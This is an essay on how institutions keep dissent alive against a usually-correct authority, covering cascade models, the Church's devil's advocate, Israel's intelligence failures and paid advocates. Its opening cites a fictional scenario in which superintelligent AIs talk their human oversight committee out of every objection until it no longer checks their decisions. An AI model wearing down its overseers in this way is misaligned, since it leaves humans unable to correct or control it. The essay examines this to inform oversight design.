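# Institutional designs that keep dissent alive against a usually-correct authority

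## Why deferring to a usually-correct authority hides its errors

When an authority is nearly always right, each person does best to follow it. But once everyone follows it, nobody produces the independent judgments that would expose its mistakes. Courts, armies, churches and companies have tried many remedies, such as assigning a member to argue the opposite case, paying outsiders for each error they find, publishing the opinions of the outvoted, and letting people bet against the official view. The same problem now arises with AI systems, which already answer many questions better than the people who consult them and may come to make decisions for whole societies.

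Here, an *authority* is a person, body or AI system whose judgments others follow because it is right far more often than they are. Its *error rate*, π in formulas, is the share of its decisions that are wrong. *Deference* means adopting the authority's judgment in place of one's own. An *independent check* is a judgment someone reaches without relying on the authority's answer, so any mistakes in it are not copied from the authority.

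*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a fictional example of the problem. A human Oversight Committee formally commands an army of superintelligent AIs. By July 2028 in the story, the committee has stopped objecting to anything. Whenever its members had objected, the AIs patiently explained why they were wrong, the members came to agree, and the only result was lost time. So when the AIs negotiate and carry out a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, the committee doesn't object.

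In March 2026 Kokotajlo used the committee to illustrate a distinction that *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* also discusses. People hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to do it. They hand off decisions when the systems actually make the decisions, even if a person still signs off on them. A programmer who accepts whatever a coding assistant suggests has handed off decisions on a small scale, and the committee has done so on the largest scale.

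Trustworthiness alone is not enough to justify handing off decisions. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and obey every order, yet hold different values or a different attitude to risk, and take the organisation somewhere the board never wanted to go. This would be a *value error*, a mistake about what is worth pursuing rather than about facts or means. A *governing AI*, one that in fact makes a society's most important decisions, could make value errors without lying.

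### A 99% authority and a 70% citizen

The committee's silence looks like negligence, but a simple calculation makes it look more like good sense. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that an authority gets such questions right 99% of the time (so π = 0.01), and that a citizen who looks into the matter alone gets them right 70% of the time. Suppose too that the citizen's mistakes have nothing to do with the authority's. Over 1,000 questions one would expect:

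| | Citizen right | Citizen wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority right | 693 | 297 |
| Authority wrong | 7 | 3 |

Suppose an authority answers 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a citizen answers 700 correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 304 questions, and the authority is wrong on 7 of those, or about 2.3%. It is therefore rational for the citizen to defer even when she has checked a question herself and reached a different answer.

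The same figures fit the committee's experience. If each objection has a 2.3% chance of being sound, there is about an even chance that none of 30 objections is sound. Members who gave up after 30 failures would have only weak evidence, a factor of two, that the authority was flawless rather than wrong one time in a hundred. The evidence is even weaker in the scenario because the AIs themselves did the explaining.

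Together, though, checks as poor as the citizen's can overturn the authority. A dissent is 7/3 times as likely when the authority is wrong as when it is right (70% against 30%), and a confirmation moves the odds by the same factor in the other direction. After k net dissents (dissents minus confirmations), the odds that the authority is wrong are (7/3)^k to 99. The authority is still more likely to be right after five net dissents, at 1.4 to 1, but more likely to be wrong after six, at 1.6 to 1.

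If 101 citizens check, about 71 should dissent when the authority is wrong and about 30 when it is right, with a standard deviation of between four and five in either case. The two ranges hardly overlap. Even 54 dissents against 47 confirmations would mean that the authority was more likely wrong than right.

But each of the 101 can reason as the single citizen did. If they all check privately and then defer, the 71 who disagree with the authority never say so. If they expect to defer whatever they find, they have no reason to check, so no one forms a dissenting view.

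Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, defends deference that rests on a person's own judgment about whom to trust, and counts people as "independent enough" for political purposes as long as they can still decide critically whether to accept what others tell them. The citizen meets that standard, so her deference is not blind and her autonomy is intact. But the error stays hidden, because the public needed the result of her check, and her well-reasoned decision to trust the authority does not provide it.

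The example assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that, given the true answer, whether one check comes out right has no bearing on whether the others do or whether the authority does. If all 101 citizens instead read one newspaper analysis and repeat its conclusion, their dissents count as only one, and the authority remains a 42-to-1 favourite. If the citizens and the authority have a *shared blind spot*, so that whatever misled the authority misleads them too, they will confirm its error in large numbers.

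People tend to treat reports as independent even when they have a common source. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of research, calls this "correlation neglect". In some of the models it reviews, this habit makes a population steadily more confident of a wrong answer.

The example also assumes that people know the 99% figure. They can learn such a figure only where there is *ground truth*, an outcome or fact that all sides accept as settling who was right. An authority may earn its reputation on questions of fact and then receive the same deference on questions of value, where nobody has been able to measure its accuracy.

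### How a cascade starts

This kind of silence can arise even without an authority. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing one after another between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is slightly more likely to be the better one, by 51% to 49%, and each person has a private hint of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that hint, and because it cancels out her own, she relies on the initial 51% and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her hint, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 end up in A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own hint, the third would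 have chosen B, and so would everyone after.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this pattern. A person is in an *informational cascade* when it is optimal for her to follow those ahead of her regardless of her own information. In the paper's basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is, at the outset, equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees the choices of those before her but not their signals.

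The 2021 survey gives an example in which Ann, Bob and Carol decide in turn whether to adopt an option, each with a private signal about whether it is good. Ann follows her signal. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he does as she did, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose both adopt. Carol then knows that Ann's signal was favourable and that Bob's probably was, which outweighs one unfavourable signal of her own, so she adopts whatever her own signal is. Everyone after her is in the same position. If Ann and Bob choose differently, Carol follows her own signal, as Ann did. Eventually one option gets two choices ahead, and from then on people's choices no longer reveal their private information.

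If each person alone judges correctly with probability p, the crowd settles on the right option with probability p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. At p = 0.7 this is about 75%, so a million people together do barely better than one of them would alone. If they could see one another's signals as well as the choices, they would almost surely converge on the right option.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch prove that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies her, so a cascade starts at once. They also prove that when all followers are equally accurate, a leader slightly less accurate than they are leaves everyone from the third person on better off than a slightly more accurate leader would, because the second person uses his own signal instead of copying her.

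An authority that is right 99% of the time is an extreme case of such a leader. Its followers are right far more often than the leaderless crowd, so it has not made them worse off. Their only loss is the extra accuracy they could have gained by pooling their own checks to correct its answers.

The authority's accuracy makes a cascade harder to break. An ordinary cascade rests on one or two people's signals, so a little new public information can break it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculate that at p = 0.75, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade rises from 81% to 98% if, on average, ten independent signals per thousand people become public. Against the 99% authority, a single public dissent changes nobody's behaviour. The next citizen's own check could alter what she does only after five net dissents.

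A partial remedy is for judges to vote from most junior to most senior, so that juniors commit themselves before hearing the most respected judge. The survey reports that, according to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted this way. US Navy courts use a similar order today. Banerjee's remedy follows the same logic, in that people could all agree beforehand to keep the first few deciders from seeing anyone else's choice.

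Laboratory subjects are more stubborn than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments on social learning, which according to *The Wisdom Of Others* contain 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. The average player went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a fully rational player would do so at any odds above even. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute his estimates in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* Even if he is right, such stubbornness gives little protection against a very good authority, because odds of 42 to 1 are far above his average player's threshold. Incentives can also weaken this stubbornness. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, observed substantial cascades when they rewarded subjects for conforming.

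### Why nobody pays for the check

In the basic cascade model, everyone gets a signal for free, but real checks take time and skill. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues examine what happens when people must pay even a small amount for a signal. Ann buys one if the price is low enough. Bob sees her choice and realises that a contrary signal would at most leave him indifferent, so buying one cannot improve his decision. He copies Ann without buying a signal, and everyone after him does the same, so even a million people would all be acting on Ann's information alone.

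The citizen who faces an authority that is right 99% of the time has even less reason than Bob to pay for a check. No result would change what she does, so the check is worth nothing to her, though it may be worth a lot to the public. Suppose a wrong decision costs each of a million people one dollar. A 1% error rate then means an expected loss of $10,000 per decision, and 101 independent checks, honestly pooled, would remove nearly all of it. The public could pay each checker about $99 and still break even, but no checker acting for herself would pay anything. Checking is in this respect a *public good*. The checker bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit, so people left to themselves do too little of it.

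The shortfall may compound over time. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a community whose members learn about their own circumstances by working things out for themselves. This effort also adds a little to the general knowledge they all use, but they aren't paid for that contribution. When good personal advice from an AI replaces the effort, the contribution is lost too. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort readily enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice remains good. Welfare can therefore fall as the AI becomes more accurate.

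This is a theoretical result, and it depends heavily on how people respond. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse is unlikely where professional norms, curiosity or institutional obligation keep people making an effort. This is useful for institutional design because institutions can impose obligations. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also find that, in their model, better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare. But the form of pooling matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing specialised local aggregators of knowledge with a single global one worsens learning about at least some part of the world.

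In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended dissent as a public good, arguing that silencing an opinion harms everyone else more than it harms the person who holds it. If the opinion is right, others lose the chance to correct themselves, and if it is wrong, they lose the firmer understanding that comes from answering it. The loss from silencing wrong opinions matters most here, because nearly all dissents from a very good authority are wrong.

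In *Conformity and Dissent*, Sunstein (2002) emphasizes that people who follow others fail to reveal what they know, so society loses the information. He adds that people also want others' good opinion, a motive the cascade models leave out. In the worked example, 297 of every 304 dissents are mistaken, so a citizen who voiced all of hers would soon look like a crank. In his later book *Conformity*, as quoted by Econlib, Sunstein writes that well-functioning institutions promote dissent partly for the dissenters' sake "but mostly to protect interests of their own".

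### Producing a dissent, hearing it and acting on it

An error gets corrected only if someone dissents, someone with influence hears the dissent, and whoever controls the decision acts on it. The cases so far fail at different steps. In the cascade with free signals, Carol may well have evidence against the majority, but her successors never learn of it because they see only her choice. When signals cost money, she doesn't acquire the evidence at all. The Oversight Committee got a hearing for every objection and had the formal power to command, but it ran out of objections.

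Securing one of these steps does little for the others. A cash reward for proven errors gives people a reason to look for them, but it does not oblige the authority to change course. A guaranteed right to publish a minority report gets a dissent heard, but it is of no use if nobody has formed one. Goodin thinks citizens whose objections the authorities have "heard and overruled" can have good reason to go along if they expect the procedure to serve them well over the long run. An authority that is right 99% of the time will also usually be right to overrule an objection.

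It is therefore hard to set a rule for when the authority should act on dissent. If it gave way every time a single citizen dissented, its accuracy would fall from 99% to her 70%, but if it never gave way, the checks would be wasted. A workable rule needs a threshold, such as the six net dissents, or an *adjudicator*, someone who decides whether a claimed error is real.

The worked example needs six dissenters because it treats each dissent as a bare vote. One citizen is enough if they can point to the misread document or the failed step in the calculation, because a demonstrated error counts for more than any track record. The main quantity to watch in most of these designs is therefore the *detection rate*, *d*, which is the chance that one check finds and demonstrates an existing error.

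## Devil's advocates and red teams

When nobody has a reason of their own to object, an institution can make objecting somebody's job. A *devil's advocate* is a person assigned to argue against a position regardless of what they believe, and a *red team* is a group assigned to attack a plan or system to find its weaknesses. Both are paid to do the checking that the citizen in the worked example had no reason to do. Their usefulness depends on who appoints them, what they are allowed to see, who receives their objections and whether anyone has to answer those objections.

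### The promoter of the faith

The original devil's advocate was an official of the Catholic Church, the promoter of the faith, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Burtsell explained in *Advocatus Diaboli* (1907) that the promoter had to write down every possible argument against a candidate, even ones that seemed slight. The role is older than the separate office, which Fanning dates to 1708 in *Promotor Fidei* (1911). Burtsell traces the first formal mention of the role to the reign of Leo X, who became pope in 1513, and in 1631 Urban VIII ruled that no step towards sainthood was valid without the promoter or his deputy.

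The promoter saw every document in a case and wrote the questions for witnesses outside Rome. He looked for natural explanations of supposed miracles and for selfish motives behind supposedly heroic deeds. According to Fanning, a case could go no further until someone had satisfactorily answered the difficulties he raised. He could therefore hold up a case without convincing anyone that the candidate was unworthy, because the candidate's supporters had to resolve his doubts.

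The 1983 reform of canonization ended what the encyclopedia entry *Devil's Advocate* calls the promoter's "legal adversarial role". In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, John Paul II (1983) assigned officials called relators to prepare each case by compiling the file on the candidate's virtues, martyrdom or miracles. The promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians, votes in it and writes the report on it. Historians review the older cases and a medical board examines reported healings, but the new rules do not assign anyone to argue against the candidate, and they do not halt a case until someone answers an objection.

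Delay was one reason for the change, and bishops had been asking for a simpler process. Royo, a promoter quoted in Martínez-Bordiú's *Meet the modern-day devil's advocate in the process of canonization*, compares the old procedure to "a very tight funnel" in which cases got stuck because one man had to study them all.

When errors are rare, any compulsory critic uses a lot of resources for each error corrected. Suppose the authority errs in a share π of decisions, the critic demonstrates a share *d* of those errors, and hearing and answering the critic takes resources worth *c* per decision. The arrangement is then worthwhile only if correcting an error is worth more than *c*/(π*d*). With an error rate of 1% and a detection rate of one half, that threshold is 200*c*. A compulsory critic is therefore easier to justify for a decision that is hard to reverse, such as declaring a saint, than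 for routine business.

After the reform, the Church chose more people for beatification, the step before sainthood. Barro and McCleary (2011), in *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009*, found that John Paul II and his successor Benedict XVI did so at a much higher rate than earlier popes. The weakening of the devil's advocate may not explain the increase, because the pope who weakened the office also chose whom to beatify, and Barro and McCleary connect beatifications since about 1900 with competition from Protestant churches. The higher rate also doesn't prove that more mistakes got through, because there is no independent way to check who was a saint.

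### Assigned and genuine dissent in experiments

In the 1980s management researchers began to test whether groups decide better with built-in opposition. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three ways for groups to analyse a business case. Under devil's advocacy, half of the group drew up a recommendation and the other half criticised it. Under dialectical inquiry, the second half also had to build a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Under consensus, everyone talked until they agreed. Both forms of opposition produced better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found devil's advocacy more effective than relying on unchallenged expert advice, but the advantage of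 dialectical inquiry was less clear.

These studies show that an assigned critic can be better than none. Psychologists also asked whether an assigned critic is as good as someone who actually disagrees. In an early comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led listeners to think of further support for the view they already held, an effect called *cognitive bolstering*. Those listeners did not know what the advocate believed, so Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Some participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the position she was arguing, some knew that she disagreed, and some did not know. Others faced a dissenter who held the minority view and had no assigned role. The genuine dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions participants produced.

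In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. Someone who sincerely disagrees jolts them into thinking again, even if the arguments are the same.

Some of this indifference to role-play is rational. The citizen's dissent in the worked example is evidence because she dissents more often when the authority is wrong. A devil's advocate objects whether the authority is right or wrong, so the objection itself is not evidence. The chance that the authority is wrong stays at 1% unless listeners find merit in the advocate's arguments.

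But this cannot be the whole explanation, because an advocate whom listeners know to be sincere should be as informative as any other dissenter, and in the 2001 experiment she still did worse. The label itself seems to make people take the argument less seriously. James Thomson, who worked on Asia policy under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described a similar case in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). When the senior diplomat George Ball began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate. They invited him to speak from time to time, and everyone felt that the case against escalation had received a full hearing, while the escalation continued.

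In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared the effects of real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members already favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent groups from seeking out information that supported their existing favourite. Confidence explained an important part of the difference, which suggests that groups with a real minority were less sure of themselves and so more willing to look at unwelcome evidence.

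*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used the same combination of conditions to study people's tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Over a series of decisions, this tendency fell in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate. This result suggests that devil's advocacy can make an existing disagreement more useful.

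The evidence is thin relative to how heavily people rely on it. The 2002 study had 201 participants in 67 groups, or about 17 groups per condition if the researchers divided them evenly, so it could detect only fairly large effects. The experiments also measured different things (the quality of plans, the number of ideas, the search for information, the money spent), which may explain some of the apparent conflict between the management and psychological studies. None of the experiments set the critic against an authority with a record of being right 99% of the time.

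The advice to prefer genuine dissent is hard to follow when the authority is usually correct. A manager can order someone to play devil's advocate but can't make that person actually disagree. If the authority has persuaded everyone, there are no sincere dissenters to recruit. The institution might still find someone who disagrees with everything, but that person's objections carry as little information as those of someone paid to object.

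### Language models in the role

A language model can easily supply objections, and no group member has to risk their reputation by making them. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* with 138 groups of three strangers, who discussed by text chat which of three candidates was best for a faculty job. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew.

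In two of the three conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing which candidate was right. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by arguing for another option when the group was agreeing too fast. After each message, the model scored the likely usefulness of each intervention from 0 to 100 and intervened only if the highest score was above 70. The number of groups that agreed unanimously on the right candidate rose from 15 of 46 (32.6%) without the model to 26 of 46 (56.5%) in each of the two conditions with it, one where it addressed the whole group and one where it wrote to each member privately.

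Most participants who had the model's help saw a devil's-advocate message, but nearly all of them also saw a summary, so it is unknown how much the objections contributed. Participants also began with three different favourites, resembling the mixed groups in which Greitemeyer and colleagues found a benefit rather than a group that has deferred to an authority. Córdova and colleagues point out that the task would be harder if all members initially leaned towards the same wrong candidate.

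*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, again with the information split among them. Facilitators, whether human or GPT-4o, got people to share more of what they knew, but this had no significant effect on the groups' decisions. The study tested facilitation rather than devil's advocacy, so it does not directly contradict the 2026 result, but it does make it risky to rely heavily on one success with 46 groups per condition.

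The model may be more useful to the person who already disagrees. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said the artificial devil's advocate made them feel less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". The measured rise in junior members' *psychological safety*, their sense that they could speak up without being punished, was small and not statistically significant. Another participant came to ignore the model as the discussion went on. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a prototype whose devil's advocate presents the views of outnumbered members. In principle, this gives the group a sincere objection without exposing the person who holds it, though the group may still discount it because a machine delivers it.

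### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has the best-known modern devil's advocate, a unit that was created after one disaster and failed to prevent another. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, describes the unit's history. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise, although its military intelligence directorate, Aman, had ample information that they were about to attack. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed Aman's fixed belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. This belief became known as the *conceptzia*, or concept. On the commission's recommendation, Aman created a unit to challenge its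 own assessments and called it Ipcha Mistabra, which is Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary".

By 2023 Israel's leaders had a new concept, that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was neither willing nor able to mount a major attack. The devil's advocate unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. Its head disagreed with the concept and, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, said so four times in the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October. He sent written notes to decision-makers throughout the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He also gave a speech at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment on 26 September and spoke the next day at a weekly discussion that the head of military intelligence attended. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving towards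 normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was showing signs of recovery. Hamas killed about 1,200 people in the attack and took 251 hostages.

This account rests on a letter that the officer wrote in December 2023, after events had vindicated him, and that the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 later reported. The passages Channel 12 quoted predict a confrontation but give no date, method or scale. Israel had been through several limited rounds of fighting in Gaza in the previous decade, so a reader who accepted every word might still have expected another limited round of rocket fire. Even so, the notes contradicted the central assumption of Israeli policy, gave reasons, and reached the people who could have ordered a review.

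When the promoter of the faith objected, the case stopped until the people who wanted a new saint dealt with the objection. The Israeli officer's superiors didn't have to answer his warnings, because the army's deployment around Gaza stayed as it was unless someone chose to change it. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have made a difference, since the leaders had heard the warning and were unwilling to be persuaded.

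Others besides the officer raised alarms. Sentries who watched the border reported that people with maps were coming up to the fence, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. A senior commander threatened one sentry with a court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". In Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, a non-commissioned officer identified as V. warned that Hamas had practised an attack plan that Israel had already captured. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary.

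In the worked example, a handful of independent dissents can outweigh even an authority that is right 99% of the time, but only if someone combines them. Israel's senior officers instead compared each report separately with the concept, found it implausible and set it aside. Each report alone was too weak to overturn the concept. According to Hanauer and Connell, the first known request by a senior leader for a sceptical review of the evidence on Gaza came in the early hours of 7 October, shortly before the attack began.

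### Showing the failure instead of arguing for it

A red team can sometimes convince people who doubt its warning by making the failure happen. In June 1997 the US military ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a red team from the National Security Agency tried to break into the Defense Department's computer networks with commercially available equipment and software. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016) that the organisers had set aside two weeks, but the team penetrated almost the whole network within four days, including the military's national command centre. This showed officials who had thought such an attack far-fetched that it was possible. In December 1998 the department set up a joint task force to defend its networks. The exercise was only partly responsible, because a real intrusion in February 1998, which investigators traced to teenagers,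 had also alarmed the department.

The break-in settled the argument by showing that the networks could be breached. Nobody had to judge whether the red team was sincere or weigh its opinion against the track record of the engineers who believed the networks were safe.

Israel had chances to run tests of this kind. Its intelligence officers had a captured Hamas plan, code-named Jericho Wall, but dismissed it as aspirational. Hanauer and Connell suggest that analysts could have war-gamed the plan to see whether it really was beyond Hamas's abilities. They also note that the attackers began by destroying the border sensors or cutting their power. Hanauer and Connell could not establish whether the army had ever planned for the sensors failing. A red team could have tested the army's response to such a failure in a routine exercise.

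However, a red team could not have tested what Hamas wanted in the same way. Analysts who play the enemy can propose a different reading of the enemy's aims, but like a devil's advocate, they cannot prove it. Value errors are at least as hard to demonstrate in an exercise. A red team can show that a plan will fail, but if the plan succeeds at something that was not worth doing, there may be no failure to show.

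### False alarms and the remedies tried

Even an excellent critic of a very good authority will usually be wrong when it objects. Suppose a unit can choose when to object, and it objects to 90% of the authority's wrong decisions and 10% of its right ones. If the authority makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 of them wrong, the unit will raise 9 correct objections and 99 mistaken ones. There is a 42% chance that its first ten objections will all be mistaken. By then its audience may have stopped listening, like the participant who learned to ignore the language model.

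The audience would be making a mistake. An alarm from this unit raises the chance of an error from 1% to about 8%, or one in twelve, and the eleventh alarm is as informative as the first. A one-in-twelve chance is too low to justify reversing the decision, but it justifies a precaution whenever the harm prevented would be more than twelve times the burden of taking the precaution. Precautions can be modest. Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to respond on 7 October, said that one hour's warning would have been enough for him to alert the local security squads, close the approach roads and have his soldiers outside and equipped.

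One way institutions have tried to keep criticism from becoming a ritual is to make it part of many people's jobs. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, argues that agencies should train every analyst in techniques such as devil's advocacy instead of depending on a lone contrarian, and should add a protected channel for dissent if ordinary procedures fail. American intelligence agencies already train their analysts this way. Hanauer and Connell cite a RAND Corporation study that found that reports using such techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. A wider range is useful, but it doesn't mean the reports were right more often, and a mandatory paragraph of alternatives can also become a formality.

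Another remedy is to make the exercise harder. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where staff who have chosen a stock must spend several days writing out why the choice is wrong and then defend the document under questioning. She considers this about as close as a firm can get to genuine dissent without a real dissenter. In the interview she gives no figures for its effect on the firm's results. Because it takes so long, it suits only large, infrequent decisions.

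Israel has been changing both its methods and its rewards. Aman is bringing its intelligence work closer to the field and trying to overcome the arrogance and faulty assumptions that contributed to the failure, according to *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026). In October 2026 the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, honoured V. for the warning (Kempinski, *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*, 2026). The honour came three years after the attack, when events had already publicly proved V. right. It offers little to the next analyst with a one-in-twelve alarm, who will probably be wrong even if raising it was the right thing to do.

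None of these remedies restores the old promoter's power to stop a case until he has an answer. An institution could restore a limited version of that power by letting its critic lodge a fixed number of objections a year and requiring the decision-maker to reply to each in writing and name the evidence that would change the decision. The limit would reduce the work and delay involved. It would also make each objection more informative, because the critic would have a reason to save objections for the decisions that look most doubtful. But the critic's salary would still not depend on the quality of the objections.

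## Paying opposed advocates to investigate

An institution can tie critics' pay to the quality of their objections by paying them only when an objection changes the decision. This makes the critic a partisan, someone who gains if one side wins. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason to prefer two opposed partisans to a neutral investigator who looks for evidence on both sides.

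### Why a neutral investigator stops looking

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) uses a model in which a government must decide whether to expand a programme, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good case for expanding it and, independently, a good case for cutting it. If the government learns of only one case, it acts on that case. If it learns of both or neither, it leaves the programme as it is. Investigating one side takes effort *K* and turns up evidence with probability *x*. The government can see the evidence but cannot write an enforceable contract about it, so it can tie pay only to the decision.

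No payment tied to the decision will make a neutral investigator look for both the case for expanding the programme and the case for cutting it. Suppose she earns a bonus if the programme changes in either direction, and she has just found a good case for expansion. She will stop there and collect the bonus, because looking for a case for cuts means spending another *K*, and if she finds one, the two cases cancel out, the programme stays as it is and she loses the bonus. The government could instead pay her more for leaving the programme alone than for changing it, but then she would do best not to investigate at all.

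Now suppose the government hires two advocates, one who earns *w* only if the programme expands and one who earns *w* only if it shrinks. The advocate for expansion wins if she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). She will therefore investigate if

*x*(1 − *x*)*w* ≥ *K*, or *w* ≥ *K*/[*x*(1 − *x*)].

If *K* is $1,000 and *x* is 0.3, *w* must be at least $4,762. Each advocate wins 21% of the time, so that minimum just covers the effort on average. Although both advocates are partisan, together they find what a diligent neutral investigator would have found. *Partisan Advocates* extends the comparison to contracts that can pay for the information itself, and partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents.

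Advocates cost more when evidence can turn up partway through the search. In a model by Beniers and colleagues, both advocates search at the same time over two periods. If the advocate for expansion finds evidence in the first period, her opponent can at best restore the status quo. To keep him searching, the government must also pay when the status quo is kept, so an advocate sometimes gets paid without having found anything. Suppose each side has a 60% chance of having a case, and each period of searching finds an existing case half the time. An advocate whose effort costs $1,700 on average then collects about $4,667, a surplus that economists call a *rent*. If one advocate instead finishes both periods of searching before the other starts, the government can base the second advocate's pay on what the first one found. Each advocate's rent then falls from $2,967 to $400, but the decision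 takes twice as long.

Beniers and colleagues read Dewatripont and Tirole's result as an argument for *adversarial* legal systems, in which each party gathers evidence for its own side. In an *inquisitorial* system, an official investigates both sides. The Catholic Church moved toward this system when it stopped assigning anyone to argue against candidates for sainthood. An inquisitorial system avoids the expense of a second investigator and the rents or delays of a contest, but it relies on professional pride or supervision to keep the official investigating once a good case for one side has appeared. The drawback of an adversarial system is that advocates hide whatever hurts their case from the decision maker.

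The argument for advocates also depends on evidence that the decision maker can check. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader whose advisers can't prove what they report. Adding a second adviser can make the first one stop telling the truth, because each report then moves the decision less and a biased adviser can misreport with less risk of pushing the decision further than he wants. The leader is sometimes better off dropping a loyal adviser to keep a better-informed one honest.

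### Disagreement as a motive

People may also investigate without a bonus if they think the decision maker is mistaken. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a decision maker who wants to choose a number as close as possible to an unknown true value, such as the right size for a budget. Her adviser wants the same thing, but his initial estimate is higher than hers by µ. The harder he works, the more likely he is to find a piece of evidence, which he can hide but not falsify.

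Suppose first that any evidence he obtains becomes public. Without evidence, she follows her own estimate, which he thinks is off by µ. With it, they both revise their estimates, and the gap between them shrinks to (1 − ρ)µ, where ρ is the weight that the evidence deserves relative to prior opinion. If the cost of a mistake is the square of its size, the adviser's expected gain from obtaining evidence is

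(reduction in uncertainty) + µ² − (1 − ρ)²µ².

Suppose the initial uncertainty has a variance of 1 and the evidence deserves the same weight as prior opinion, so that ρ = ½. A like-minded adviser (µ = 0) then gains 0.5 from the evidence. An adviser whose estimate differs from the decision-maker's by one standard deviation (µ = 1) gains 1.25, so his incentive to investigate is two and a half times as strong. He and the decision-maker each expect the evidence to bring the other round.

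If only the adviser sees the evidence, he withholds any that would move the decision-maker moderately away from his view, but discloses strongly contrary evidence because it changes his own mind too. She knows he may be withholding evidence, so when he reports that he found nothing, she moves her decision away from his view. This gives him a further reason to investigate, because having nothing to report now leads to a decision he likes less.

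If an adviser's effort were fixed, a decision-maker would do best with a like-minded adviser, who hides nothing. Che and Kartik prove that when the adviser chooses how much effort to make, the decision-maker does better with at least some difference of opinion. If the difference is small, the loss from hidden evidence is negligible compared with the gain from extra effort. The proof concerns small differences, so it doesn't justify hiring the adviser who disagrees most.

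Che and Kartik also find that letting the adviser make the decision can weaken his motive to investigate, because he no longer has anyone to persuade. An opposition with the power to decide might therefore investigate less than one that has to persuade someone else.

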